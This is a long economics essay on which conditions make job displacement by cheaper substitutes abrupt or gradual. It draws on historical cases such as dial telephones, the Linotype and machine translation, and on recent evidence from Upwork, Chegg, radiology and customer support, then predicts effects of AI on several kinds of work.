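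The paper's own figures show quite a strong link between ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit the pattern expected from substitution, either losing share where people used ChatGPT relatively often or gaining share where they used it relatively little. If ChatGPT use and changes in share were unrelated, one might expect about half to fit.

The method may hide some substitution because it measures both ChatGPT use and later growth relative to each category's share of Upwork posts in early 2023. A category that had unusually few posts in those months would appear to have heavy ChatGPT use, and then strong growth when its posts returned to normal.

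The evidence that clients still need people is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Mobile app development's share of Upwork posts rose by 2.27 percentage points in the year to early 2026, and the share for video and animation rose by 1.38 points. AI can do at least part of this work. But the study measures how often people use ChatGPT for a task, not whether AI could do it, and its sample of consumer conversations excludes AI tools from other companies. Posts related to AI had budgets about 52 percent higher than similar posts but hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher, so the projects were larger.

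Shares also hide changes in the total. If every category lost half its posts, none would lose any share.

### Did any category lose half its demand?

Content writing on Upwork very probably did, and in about two years. Chin and colleagues do not publish the number of posts, but their shares allow a rough estimate:

1. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled from January 2025 to June 2026.
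2. They say its share of ChatGPT use in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If ChatGPT use was fairly stable, the Upwork share in early 2023 was about 4.8 percent.
3. By early 2025 the Upwork share was 1.84 percent, a fall of about 62 percent. A year later it was 1.27 percent.

Upwork's total number of posts also fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so the number of content writing posts must have fallen by a larger percentage than their share of all posts did. The estimate would be wrong about the halving only if ChatGPT users had asked for much less writing in early 2025 than in the following year.

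This would be abrupt displacement by the definition used here if hiring fell along with posts. Some narrower markets may have halved even sooner. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that posts for writing companies' "About us" pages were 59 percent below the expected level within ten months. The expected level had risen with the comparison group, so the actual fall was about 52 percent. They warn against relying on single groups, some of which were already changing before ChatGPT.

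If writing and translation work on Fiverr kept falling by 24 percent a year, it would halve in about two and a half years. But none of the platforms has lost half its total work, and these figures don't show how many writers found clients elsewhere. Translators' overall employment has fallen far more slowly.

### Chegg and the price of an answer

Chegg, an American company, sold students answers to homework questions for roughly $15 to $20 a month. Subscribers could look up millions of stored answers immediately, but they had to wait for an expert, often a freelancer in India, to answer a new question. ChatGPT answered new questions in seconds for free.

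Those answers were often wrong at first. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 57 percent of a standard set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4 solved 92 percent, but using it in ChatGPT initially cost $20 a month, about as much as Chegg. Students who need help with a problem also can't easily spot a mistake in the answer.

In May 2023, Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was hurting growth in new customers, and the share price fell by almost half in a day. The number of subscribers fell much more slowly at first, from 5.3 million in the second quarter of 2022 to 4.4 million two years later, a drop of 17 percent, according to Chegg's quarterly reports. It then fell by about 40 percent in one year, to 2.6 million in the second quarter of 2025. Third-quarter revenue fell by 53 percent between 2022 and 2025, from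 about $165 million to $78 million.

Chegg lost some customers to the free chatbot while it was still unreliable, but most of its losses came after free chatbots had become much better. This fits Christensen's view that most customers wait until a cheap product is good enough before switching.

Chegg's staff lost their jobs even faster. The company announced job cuts of 23 percent in June 2024, 21 percent that November, 22 percent in May 2025 and 45 percent in October 2025. If it hired nobody in between, about a quarter of the staff remained after sixteen months. These figures don't include the freelance experts, whose work may have fallen by more or less than revenue because Chegg could sell a stored answer many times.

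Chegg also blames Google, which began showing AI-written summaries above its search results. Chegg sued Google in February 2025 and reported that visits from non-subscribers had been 49 percent lower that January than a year earlier. The summaries can't explain Chegg's losses before May 2024, when Google introduced them widely in the United States. They could explain much of the steep fall afterwards, but OpenAI began giving free users a much better model, GPT-4o, the same week as Google's rollout. Students who went straight to ChatGPT would also have stopped visiting Chegg, so the drop in visits doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Chegg's lawsuit also gives it a reason to stress Google's part.

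## Which conditions separate abrupt displacement from gradual displacement?

The homework company Chegg and content writers on Upwork each lost about half their business within three years of ChatGPT's release. Translators have competed with free software since 2006 and still have far more than half their jobs. The substitute cost almost nothing in all three markets, so a large price gap can't explain why some losses are fast and others slow. A rule for when a single buyer switches to a substitute helps explain the difference.

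### The switching rule

A buyer changes to the substitute when

price gap + value of faster turnaround > loss from lower quality + checking cost + switching cost.

Each term is an amount of money per order. The loss from lower quality is the most this buyer would pay to get the human version instead of the checked machine version. Switching costs, such as new equipment, are usually one-time, so they matter less to a buyer with many orders. A cost of $500 adds $5 to each of 100 orders but $100 to each of five.

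Esposito and Zhang (2026) use nearly the same rule in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, which models a whole economy. In their model, a producer gives a task to AI when computing, review and expected correction together cost no more than a worker's time.

A single buyer usually switches a given task to a machine entirely or not at all. In the model by Banerjee and colleagues, the buyer assigns the whole task to the cheapest option, so a small change in costs can move all of it from a person to a machine, unless the buyer has to keep a minimum share of human work. A market declines gradually only if its buyers or tasks differ, or if buyers take time to act.

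### How many buyers are close to switching?

Suppose a person charges $100 for a report, a machine charges $2, and checking the machine's report costs $20. Ignoring turnaround time and switching costs, a buyer saves $78 by using the machine, so every buyer who values the lost quality at less than $78 switches.

If buyers are similar, with losses spread evenly from $70 to $90, 40 percent switch. If a better machine then cuts every loss by a tenth, the losses run from $63 to $81 and 83 percent switch. In a market of varied buyers, with losses spread evenly from $0 to $400, the same improvement raises the share only from 19.5 to 21.7 percent.

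| Share of buyers who switch | Similar buyers | Varied buyers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 19.5% |
| If the machine is free | 50% | 20% |
| If every quality loss falls by a tenth | 83% | 21.7% |
| If checking costs $10 | 90% | 22% |

The varied buyers also have a higher average loss, but the spread matters by itself. If their losses ranged from $0 to $160, they would average $80, the same as for the similar buyers, yet the better machine would raise the share who switch only from 49 to 54 percent.

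In this example, the machine's price is already only $2, so lowering it further would hardly affect whether buyers switch. Reducing the cost of checking would affect it far more. Faster turnaround has the same effect as cheaper checking, so a buyer who would pay $10 extra to have the report today switches as readily as one whose checking cost fell by $10.

Checking is also paid work, so human work falls by less than the share of buyers who switch. If $20 of checking is a fifth as much work as writing the report, the market of similar buyers has 68 percent of its original human work before the machine improves. The better machine reduces that by about half, to 33 percent. In the market of varied buyers, the same improvement removes only 2 percent of the remaining work.

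Nobody can observe these quality losses directly, and inferring from a collapse that the buyers were alike would be circular. Evidence that buyers are similar has to come from elsewhere, such as what they order or what the law requires of them.

### The cases side by side

The last column gives the time it took for half the work to go, or the nearest available measure.

| Substitute | Price gap | Turnaround | Quality against human work | Checking cost | Who decides | How the work is bought | Growth in demand | Years to lose half |
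|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones | Unknown for AT&T, none for callers | 2.4 seconds saved per call | About equal | Unknown | Regional telephone company | Wages | Strong in the 1920s | Under 2 for young women in a converted city, over 20 nationally |
| Linotype | 53% on labor | Setting 4 to 6 times faster | About equal | Unknown | Publisher | Mostly piece rates | Enough to restore the jobs | Under 5 for hand-setting in New York, not reached for all printers there |
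| Owens bottle machine | 93% on labor, about 15% for bottle buyers | Unknown | Better | Unknown | Licensed manufacturer | Piece rates | Output doubled, 1905–17 | About 10 for skilled workers, about 4 for hand blowers from 1911 |
| Feeding devices for bottle machines | Smaller than for the Owens machine, figure unknown | Output per machine doubled | Unknown | Unknown | Any manufacturer | Unknown | Output up a sixth, 1919–25 | Under 5 for machine operators |
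| Stone-planer | Stone 39% cheaper | Work of 7 or 8 cutters per machine | Equal if done properly | Unknown | Stoneyard or quarry | Unknown | None | About 10 in New York, 15 nationally |
| Computers and desktop publishing | Large, figure unknown | Changes visible at once | Worse for a year or two, then about equal | Unknown | Publisher, office or designer | Wages, or by the job | Strong, but others set the type | About 30 nationally, at once at Wapping |
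| Machine translation | Nearly 100% | Seconds instead of days | Worse for at least a decade | A third to half of the human price | Client or agency | By the word, or wages | Strong, mostly met by software | Not reached by 2025 |
| Microstock (no automation) | About 99% | Little change | Worse at first | Unknown | Each customer | By the picture | Getty's licenses at least doubled | Unknown for work, about 5 for Getty's rights-managed revenue |
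| AI stock images | None for buyers | None for buyers | Equal or better | Unknown | Each customer | Subscription | Sales up 82% | Not reached, non-AI sales down 28% |
| ChatGPT for Upwork's content writing | Nearly 100% | Seconds instead of days | Unknown | Unknown | Each client | By the job | Unknown | About 2 for job posts |
| Chatbots for Chegg's homework help | 100% for the free version | Seconds instead of a wait | Worse at first | Unknown | Each student | Monthly subscription | Unknown | About 3 for revenue |

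Counts of workers can miss lost hours. Barnett reports that from 1912 the national agreement for hand blowers required bottle manufacturers to make "every effort" to divide work with idle men, so the blowers probably lost more work than the fall in their number suggests.

Five of the eleven substitutes were not inferior to what they replaced: dial telephones, the Linotype, the Owens machine, the stone-planer and AI stock images. These cases can show how fast a cheaper method spreads, but not whether buyers accept worse work. The people losing the work sometimes disputed the substitute's quality. In 1893 a writer in the Stone Cutters' Journal said that the surface of machine-planed stone rotted. But according to Barnett, the trade had long understood that planed stone lasts as well as hand-cut stone if the machine does not cut deep enough to bruise the surface.

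Machine translation, microstock, early desktop publishing and the first chatbots were worse than what they replaced. In none of these cases is there good evidence that human work halved within five years while the substitute was still clearly worse:

- The number of employed translators and interpreters grew during the decade of statistical translation.
- Chegg lost most of its subscribers only after free chatbots had improved.
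- Getty's rights-managed revenue halved in about five years, but many of those customers moved to other pictures by human photographers.
- Nobody counted the typesetting lost in the first two years of desktop publishing.

Content writing on Upwork could be the exception. No study measured the quality of what those clients used instead.

### Which conditions mattered most?

The table and the comparisons within each case suggest this rough order of importance:

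1. How buyers pay for the work, and how many people have to decide before it stops
2. How similar the buyers' needs are
3. Whether extra demand creates work for the same people
4. The cost of checking
5. The size of the price gap, once it is large

The top two conditions could easily be reversed. Checking might rank higher with more data, since the table has a figure for only one case. Turnaround is not in the list because it improved together with price in the digital cases, so their effects can't be separated.

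### Do larger price gaps bring faster losses?

Price gaps did not predict the speed of displacement in these cases. The Owens machine had a larger price gap than the feeding devices but did not spread faster, and translators faced a gap similar to that of Upwork's content writers but did not lose their work as quickly. Where the gap was nearly total, the time to lose half the work ranged from about two years to more than nineteen.

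This is partly because the saving has to reach whoever makes the decision. Bottle buyers received little of the saving from the Owens machine. Stock image customers received none from AI, although many chose AI images anyway.

A price gap seems to be needed to start displacement, since a machine that saved nobody any money would probably not have displaced anyone and would not be in the table. Beyond a certain point, though, the size of the gap does little to predict how fast displacement will go.

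### One decision or thousands

When one employer decides for a whole workplace, a task can disappear overnight. This happened at telephone exchanges after a cutover, at the Melbourne Age, at glass factories that changed machines, and at Wapping. Workers don't always lose their jobs when the task disappears. At the New York Times, they had job guarantees.

Such local shocks spread slowly across the country in the case of the telephone, because each workplace changed at a different time. But the feeding devices spread through the bottle industry within five years, even though each manufacturer decided separately. Most of the Linotype's displacement of hand-setting also happened within a few years.

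Dial service spread slowly largely because its value varied widely between cities. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of switching calls rises with the number of possible connections, and so roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. The saving from automation does too. A city with 20,000 subscribers would then save about 100 times as much as a town with 2,000. Even if the equipment cost ten times as much in the city, each dollar spent there would save ten times as much as a dollar spent in the town. In 1940, 43.5 percent of Americans lived in rural areas, where automation would have saved less. As with the varied buyers in the example, each improvement in the equipment made dial worthwhile in only some of AT&T's exchanges.

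A union or regulator can make switching more expensive. In 1898 Chicago's stonecutters demanded that stoneyards employ at least four hand cutters for every planer, but settled for two for each single planer. New York's union required five in 1901, according to Barnett. The number of stonecutters in and around the city still fell by about half between 1900 and 1910, though it is unclear how long the rule lasted.

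Freelance markets produced some of the fastest losses in the table, even though thousands of clients make their own decisions. Each client can stop ordering work. In translation, where freelancers and employees face the same software, only the freelancers' numbers have clearly fallen since 2023. Short freelance jobs also disappeared faster than long ones, but short jobs are often simpler, so the form of the contract probably explains only part of the difference.

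So rapid job loss across a country seems to require decisions that buyers can make quickly and that many of them have reason to make at about the same time. The number of buyers matters less.

### Similar buyers and the cost of checking

The best evidence that buyers' needs affect the speed of displacement comes from cases where the same technology was used for buyers with different needs. The Owens machine displaced workers who blew heavy beer bottles years before it displaced those who blew small prescription bottles. On Pixiv, image generators reduced the output of illustrators more than that of comic artists, who need the same face in every panel. Shutterstock, which mainly sells generic pictures, has lost far more business than Getty, whose news customers need photographs of real events. In each case, the difference in needs can be identified without knowing how fast the losses came,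 so the argument is not circular.

This also helps explain why translation declined so slowly. The official count combines court interpreters, medical translators, people who translate hotel websites and many others, so translators as a whole resemble the market of varied buyers. Online translation work, where buyers are more alike, has fallen faster. Upwork's content writers also resemble the market of similar buyers.

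Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market where buyers differ in how much they value quality and AI can't exceed a certain standard. In the model, AI takes the cheap end of the market and people keep the top. Human work just above AI's limit disappears because it costs too much to make for the small gain in quality. In their simulation, many people lose their income before they can learn new skills, and the market then partly recovers. But they deliberately chose settings in which some human creators survive and some don't, so the simulation is not evidence that people will keep the top of the market. If AI's limit keeps rising, the part of the market left to people keeps shrinking.

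Translation is the only case with a usable figure for the cost of checking. Post-editing a machine translation costs roughly a third to half as much as human translation, compared with a fifth in the example, so the client saves much less than "free" suggests.

Better AI can reduce this cost suddenly. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues model production as a sequence of steps, where AI can take over several neighboring steps as a "chain". They find that the gains are not proportional to the improvement in AI. One reason could be that a person no longer has to check the work between steps. If the $20 in the example paid for five checks at $4 each, and a more reliable system needed only the last one, the saving would rise from $78 to $94. All the similar buyers would then switch, but only 23.5 percent of the varied ones would.

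Checking can also take more effort as the substitute spreads. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a large volume of AI content makes it harder to find anything good. This does not necessarily protect human workers, because their customers have to search through the same content and some may stop buying.

### Growth in demand can come too late

Demand grew strongly for typeset pages, bottles, translations and stock images, but only the compositors regained their jobs, because each extra page still needed a compositor to run the machine. Demand growth is therefore a poor predictor of whether jobs will recover unless it is also clear which workers or machines will do the extra work.

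Displacement also depends on how quickly AI efficiency improves. Esposito and Zhang simulate the same gain arriving at two speeds. If it arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent. If it spreads over seven years, they fall by about a quarter of one percent and recover after about seven years. The outcomes differ because existing businesses need time to expand after their costs fall. If they could expand instantly, the model would show no overall loss of hours. These figures are for a whole economy and depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism agrees with Barnett's point about when demand has to grow.

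### Do prices fall before jobs?

People can keep customers by charging less. In the example, the machine's report costs each of the similar buyers the equivalent of $92 ($2 for the machine, $20 for checking and $70 in lost quality). People who cut their price from $100 to just under $92 therefore keep all of these buyers. After the machine improves, they have to charge less than $85. In the market of varied buyers, the same cut to $92 reduces the share who switch only from 19.5 to 17.5 percent. Prices should therefore fall first when buyers are alike and the substitute has only just become good enough.

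Stock photographers earned less per picture even as customers licensed more of them. Translators' rates per word often fell by about half, while the number of employed translators stayed fairly steady. In both fields, buyers can easily compare the price of the work with the price of its substitute.

In other cases, workers lost work before their pay fell. Operators lost their jobs at a cutover with no earlier drop in pay, and the printers' union mostly refused to cut its rates. The bottle blowers' union resisted lower pay for hand work until after the first steep fall in employment, then accepted heavy cuts in 1909 and 1912, before the second steep fall. More recently, freelancers' clients posted fewer jobs that ChatGPT could do, but the budgets they offered did not clearly fall.

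Falling prices for workers' services are an unreliable early warning of job losses. They can appear years beforehand, as they did for many translators, or not at all. A wage agreement can delay price cuts, and when the substitute is nearly free, workers may be unable to afford the cut needed to keep a customer.

### When automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable

The switching rule treats each task separately. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that this is misleading when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. Michael Kremer introduced this kind of model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* illustrates the dependence between tasks with a cook who skips some steps in a recipe.

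In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality of a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and a perfect result is worth $1,000. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.5 and costs $100 a day.

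| Tasks given to machines | Quality of the result | Value | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 | $37 | $37 |
| One | 0.5 × 1/2 × 1/2 | $125 | $25 |
| Two | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | $250 | $50 |
| All three, with no worker | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | $125 | −$175 |

The firm gains from automating two tasks but not from automating only one. If the machines' quality were 0.48, the firm would do best with no machines. A slight improvement can therefore take it from no automation to automating two thirds of its tasks, so even steady progress in AI could produce sudden changes in a workplace.

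The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable. The most the employer could afford to pay for the day rises from $37 to $50, and to $247 if the machines' quality reaches 0.7. But at a quality of 0.9 it falls to $181, because a third machine could then replace the worker and still leave the employer $429. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is a realistic alternative.

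Gans and Goldfarb conclude that widely used measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks it could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. This theoretical result depends on buyers paying for better work. If they only want a report that is good enough, they won't pay more for extra quality, and the employer may use the saved time to produce the same number of reports with fewer people. Gans accepts that, similarly, there might be fewer lawyers if AI took over 90 percent of their work and demand did not grow.

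The historical cases include both outcomes. Linotype operators earned more an hour than hand compositors had, while many post-editors earn less than they did as translators, although the result depends on the worker's skill in both jobs. The model alone does not explain this difference. Demand for new pages probably helped the Linotype operators, and many translators now compete for post-editing work.

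The more valuable tasks can also move to someone else's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that keeping a group of tasks together can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. Similarly, desktop publishing let designers take over typesetters' work.

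## How far can a few chosen cases be trusted?

The conditions that seem to separate fast from slow displacement come from eleven substitutes that were not chosen at random. People remember telephone operators because the job almost disappeared. They seldom write the history of an occupation that changed little after a cheap machine arrived. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, meaning that a case enters the sample because of the result it should help to predict.

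Suppose cheap substitutes reached 100 occupations and ten of those occupations collapsed. If historians wrote about eight of the collapses and nine of the other 90 cases, readers who knew only those 17 cases might put the risk of collapse at nearly half, when it was actually one in ten.

The eleven substitutes include slow cases, such as machine translation, so comparing them can suggest what the fast ones share. The comparison can't show how often substitution is fast, because that requires a list of occupations that someone drew up before knowing what would happen to them.

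### Counting every occupation

The 1950 census provides such a list. Bessen followed its 271 detailed occupations to 2010 and found that only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that he also found 32 occupations that disappeared because demand for them fell, and five because technology made them obsolete. Even in the one clear case, the change was slow, since automatic elevators existed in 1900 but Americans took about five decades to become comfortable with them.

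Bessen counts only occupations that disappeared entirely, which is a much stricter test than losing half the work in five years. His total leaves out telephone operators and typesetters, two of the best-known cases, because he treats them as examples of partial automation. It could also leave out an occupation that lost 90 percent of its workers.

The count also depends on the distinction between automation and obsolescence. Bessen classes telegraph operators as obsolete, although they also lost their work to newer technology. Counting all five obsolete occupations along with elevator operators gives six, or about 2 percent of the list. That is still rare, but the count weights tiny and huge occupations equally and stops twelve years before ChatGPT.

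Feigenbaum and Gross also think major occupations are rarely displaced abruptly. They write that local operators disappeared "more abruptly than most occupations" that automation may threaten today. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and they published it in February 2024, when AI could do much less. A model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) gives one reason they could be right. In that model, demand for labor falls sharply when a technology covers all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for local operators. When it covers only a few, workers spend more time on the others, and demand may fall only a little or even rise.

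### Bank tellers and cash machines

Cash machines took over a large part of the teller's job, yet the number of tellers rose as banks installed the machines. Bessen calculates that full-time equivalent employment of tellers grew by 2.0 percent a year from 2000, faster than the whole labor force. A branch with cash machines needed fewer tellers and cost less to run, so banks opened more branches. In 2016 Bessen suggested that the cash machine might be "more a representative example than an exception".

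Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* presented tellers as good news, with 472,000 of them in 2018, but by 2025 there were 339,200, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. If the two counts are comparable, the occupation shrank by 28 percent in seven years. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, which starts in 2010, finds that employment fell by a similar amount and job postings by almost two thirds. As with translators, much of the loss probably fell on people who would otherwise have become tellers later.

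Smartphones seem to have hurt teller employment more than cash machines did. Someone who deposits a check by phone has less reason to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in about 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 294,500 tellers in 2035.

At the rate since 2018, teller employment falls by about 21 percent in five years, which is gradual. But an economist whose data ended in 2016 would have counted tellers as a success story, so it may be too early to judge translators or radiologists now.

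### Secretaries and word processing

Word processing let managers type their own letters, much as desktop publishing let designers set their own type. The number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, according to household survey figures in the Jamaica Gleaner's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026). That is a 40 percent fall, but it took twenty years, an average of about 12 percent every five years.

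Even this may be too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* gives a total of 3.45 million for the same year, 2024. Of these, 1.94 million were general secretaries, and the rest worked for executives, doctors or lawyers. The survey's 2.1 million is close to the number of general secretaries alone, so it may leave out specialists whom the 2004 figure included.

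Typing was only one of a secretary's tasks, along with answering telephones, arranging meetings and keeping simple accounts. Growth in health care also created jobs for medical secretaries. Employers can shrink the occupation without many dismissals, because 34 percent of its workers are 55 or older, compared with 23 percent of all workers.

The decline in general secretary jobs may be getting faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the country would lose 30,800 of these jobs in the ten years from 2024. The next edition, *Occupations with the largest job declines*, lists 1.89 million in 2025, already 54,200 fewer than in 2024. Revised data could explain part of the difference, and one year is too short to establish a trend.

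### Radiologists and image-reading software

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 percent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and 7,469 job postings were open in May 2026. Hinton now says he was speaking only about image analysis.

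Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives several reasons for the error. Most programs look for one condition in one kind of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pays for a scan only if a physician does the final reading.

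Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it. Suppose software took over all the reading and the other work grew in line with the number of scans. A department would need 64 percent as many radiologists per scan, and 56 percent more scans would bring the number of jobs back to its original level. Such growth is possible, because imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems. A radiologist who reads scans from home all day would have much less other work left.

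A good deal of substitution doesn't show up in these employment figures. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes two breast-screening trials in which AI replaced one of two human readers. Accuracy held up, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent in one trial and 46 percent in the other. A radiologist remained responsible in both.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs as a hospital system introduced AI. The number of scans rose by 16 percent, but the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled on average. These figures imply that about 40 percent fewer radiologists were reading such scans in a given month. The others may have read different scans instead, since radiologists are scarce.

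The legal protection is also beginning to weaken in Europe. In September 2026 the company Vara received certification for software that can report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's direct review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

### What would have happened anyway?

Nobody knows how many tellers, secretaries or radiologists there would be without automation. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out that many American states relaxed their limits on bank branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Banks might therefore have opened many of the new branches even without cash machines. An aging population and wider health insurance also raised demand for radiologists. If their number would have grown by 20 percent without software, the actual growth of 10 percent means there are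 about 8 percent fewer radiologists than there would have been.

The same gap can make a machine look more destructive than it was. This may have happened with the Linotype, which spread during a depression. Separating a machine's effect from other causes requires a control group of workers or places that the substitute did not reach but that otherwise faced the same conditions. Only the first four cases in this ranking have one. The order among those four, and among the rest, is a matter of judgment.

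| Rank | Case | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telephone cutovers | Similar cities with and without dial service | Main estimates leave out the largest cities |
| 2 | AI stock images | Search keywords that did and did not admit AI images | Artists can move between keywords, and estimates changed a lot between versions |
| 3 | Freelance job posts just after ChatGPT | More and less exposed kinds of work | ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison group |
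| 4 | Machine translation | Areas with more and less interest in Google Translate | Searches measure business use poorly |
| 5 | Bottle machines | Several machines and kinds of bottle in one industry | No unaffected blowers |
| 6 | Linotype | New York offices before and after | A depression in the same years |
| 7 | Stone-planer | Stonecutters before and after | Builders were changing materials |
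| 8 | Chegg and microstock | Company accounts and photographers' earnings over time | Few sellers, and several causes at once |
| 9 | Desktop publishing | National job counts decades apart | The occupational categories changed |

The best evidence comes from the switch to dial telephones, but that case is little guide to what happens when the substitute is worse than what it replaces. The estimate that content writing on Upwork halved was made without a control group, so it deserves less confidence than the earlier freelance studies.

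Comparing the cases with one another provides even weaker evidence. If five conditions matter, each either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and eleven cases can cover at most about a third of them. A ranking of the conditions by importance is therefore a hypothesis to test on new cases rather than a formula for predicting job loss.

### How AI may differ from earlier machines

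A larger and better-chosen set of historical cases could still mislead if AI behaves differently from earlier machines. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as costly to develop but cheap to copy, so one system can serve millions of users in many places at once. AT&T had to install switches and new telephones city by city, and manufacturers had to build every Linotype, but a company that already uses an AI service can receive a better model without buying new equipment. This removes one of the main reasons sudden local losses added up to a slow national decline.

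AI also keeps improving after its users adopt it. A dial exchange could not type letters, so a telephone operator who became a secretary was safe from that machine. A translator who moves into office administration today could face competition from a later version of the same software. Bank tellers also faced a second threat, mobile banking, but it arrived decades after the cash machine.

The most important difference may be the number of occupations that AI affects at once. Operators' jobs were only about 2 percent of young women's employment in the affected cities, and offices and restaurants were hiring. If a town has 100 displaced operators and 150 vacancies in other offices, all the operators can find work. But if the new technology also eliminates half the vacancies and displaces 200 clerks, 300 people compete for 75 jobs.

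Feigenbaum and Gross accept that dial telephones affected a small share of all workers compared with AI or robots. But they argue that AI is a broad category whose effects will vary from job to job, while the automatic switch only replaced labor. They think few specific uses of AI would affect a group as large as the telephone operators. This makes any single use less worrying, but many smaller uses arriving together could still close off the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise have taken.

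### Firms still have to reorganize

Access to AI does not by itself change how a company works. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. It also quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to stay together. An employer who automates one task must decide who does the rest, who checks the output and who answers for mistakes.

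Adoption can be slow in hospitals. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, radiologists initially rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI flagged and still rejected 12 percent by the second year. Payment rules also affect adoption. Software for reading mammograms spread after Medicare began to pay for it in 2001, although large studies found no gain in accuracy, according to *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026). Doctors in Danish public hospitals receive a salary, so they do not directly lose a fee when software takes over a reading. The same program could therefore spread at different speeds in two countries for reasons unrelated to its quality.

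Hospitals, banks and other large employers would need to reorganize to use AI, which is a good reason to expect delay there. Freelancers have little protection if their clients can stop ordering work, and new companies can design their work around AI from the start. Job losses could also be sudden even after a delay. For example, if Medicare began to pay for scans that no physician had read, many American hospitals would have a reason to switch at about the same time.

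## What do the cases predict for work exposed to AI, and does the evidence so far agree?

The earlier cases suggest where AI should cause job losses first, but they can't show when it will take over a given occupation. Work should disappear fastest where clients buy it by the piece, can check it quickly and lose little if it is wrong. Many of these clients have reason to switch to AI at about the same time, and they can do so without dismissing anyone.

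In waged jobs, hiring should fall before headcount, because employers can leave vacancies unfilled long before they decide on layoffs. Piecework prices may also fall early, as they did for translators and stock photographers. Salaries are a poorer warning sign, since operators' pay did not drop before a cutover.

If an employer eliminates a task all at once while other employers are hiring, as happened to telephone operators, the workers already doing it should suffer more than people who start work later. If employers only stop hiring, young people bear the loss instead, unless other work grows enough to employ them.

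### Four kinds of work

| Work | How it is bought | Checking | Cost of a mistake | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting | Often by the piece | Minutes | Usually low | Half of online freelance work gone within five years, staff jobs slower |
| Customer support | Wages or a call-center contract | Easy for simple requests | Low to moderate | Hiring stops first, then sudden cuts at single companies |
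| Routine programming | Mostly wages | Partly automatic, through tests | Varies widely | Fewer beginners hired, total depends on demand for software |
| Legal work | By the hour | Needs another lawyer | High | Less drafting per case, number of lawyers changes slowly |

The first prediction has probably already come true for content writing on Upwork. Staff copywriters should be safer for a while because they also plan campaigns and deal with colleagues.

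In customer support, many requests are alike, and one company's decision can affect thousands of workers. High turnover could hide much of the job loss. Suppose a call center has 1,000 agents, 30 percent of them leave each year, and software takes over 40 percent of the work. If the company stops hiring, it will reach the 600 agents it needs in about seventeen months without dismissing anyone. Some companies have moved faster. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites CNBC reports that Salesforce replaced 4,000 support agents with AI, and that the payments company Block cut nearly half its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary, but the company may also have hired too many people.

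Programming is harder to predict because cheaper code could lead companies to order more software. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and get it working for customers. If coding took 36 percent of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, the release would take 77 percent as long as before, allowing 30 percent more releases. This calculation is only an illustration, since the extra activity may include code that nobody needed.

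If companies want all those extra releases, they need as many programmers as before. But downloads did not rise to match, so customers may not want that much more software. Beginners will probably lose work first if experienced programmers can give AI the simple tasks that beginners used to do.

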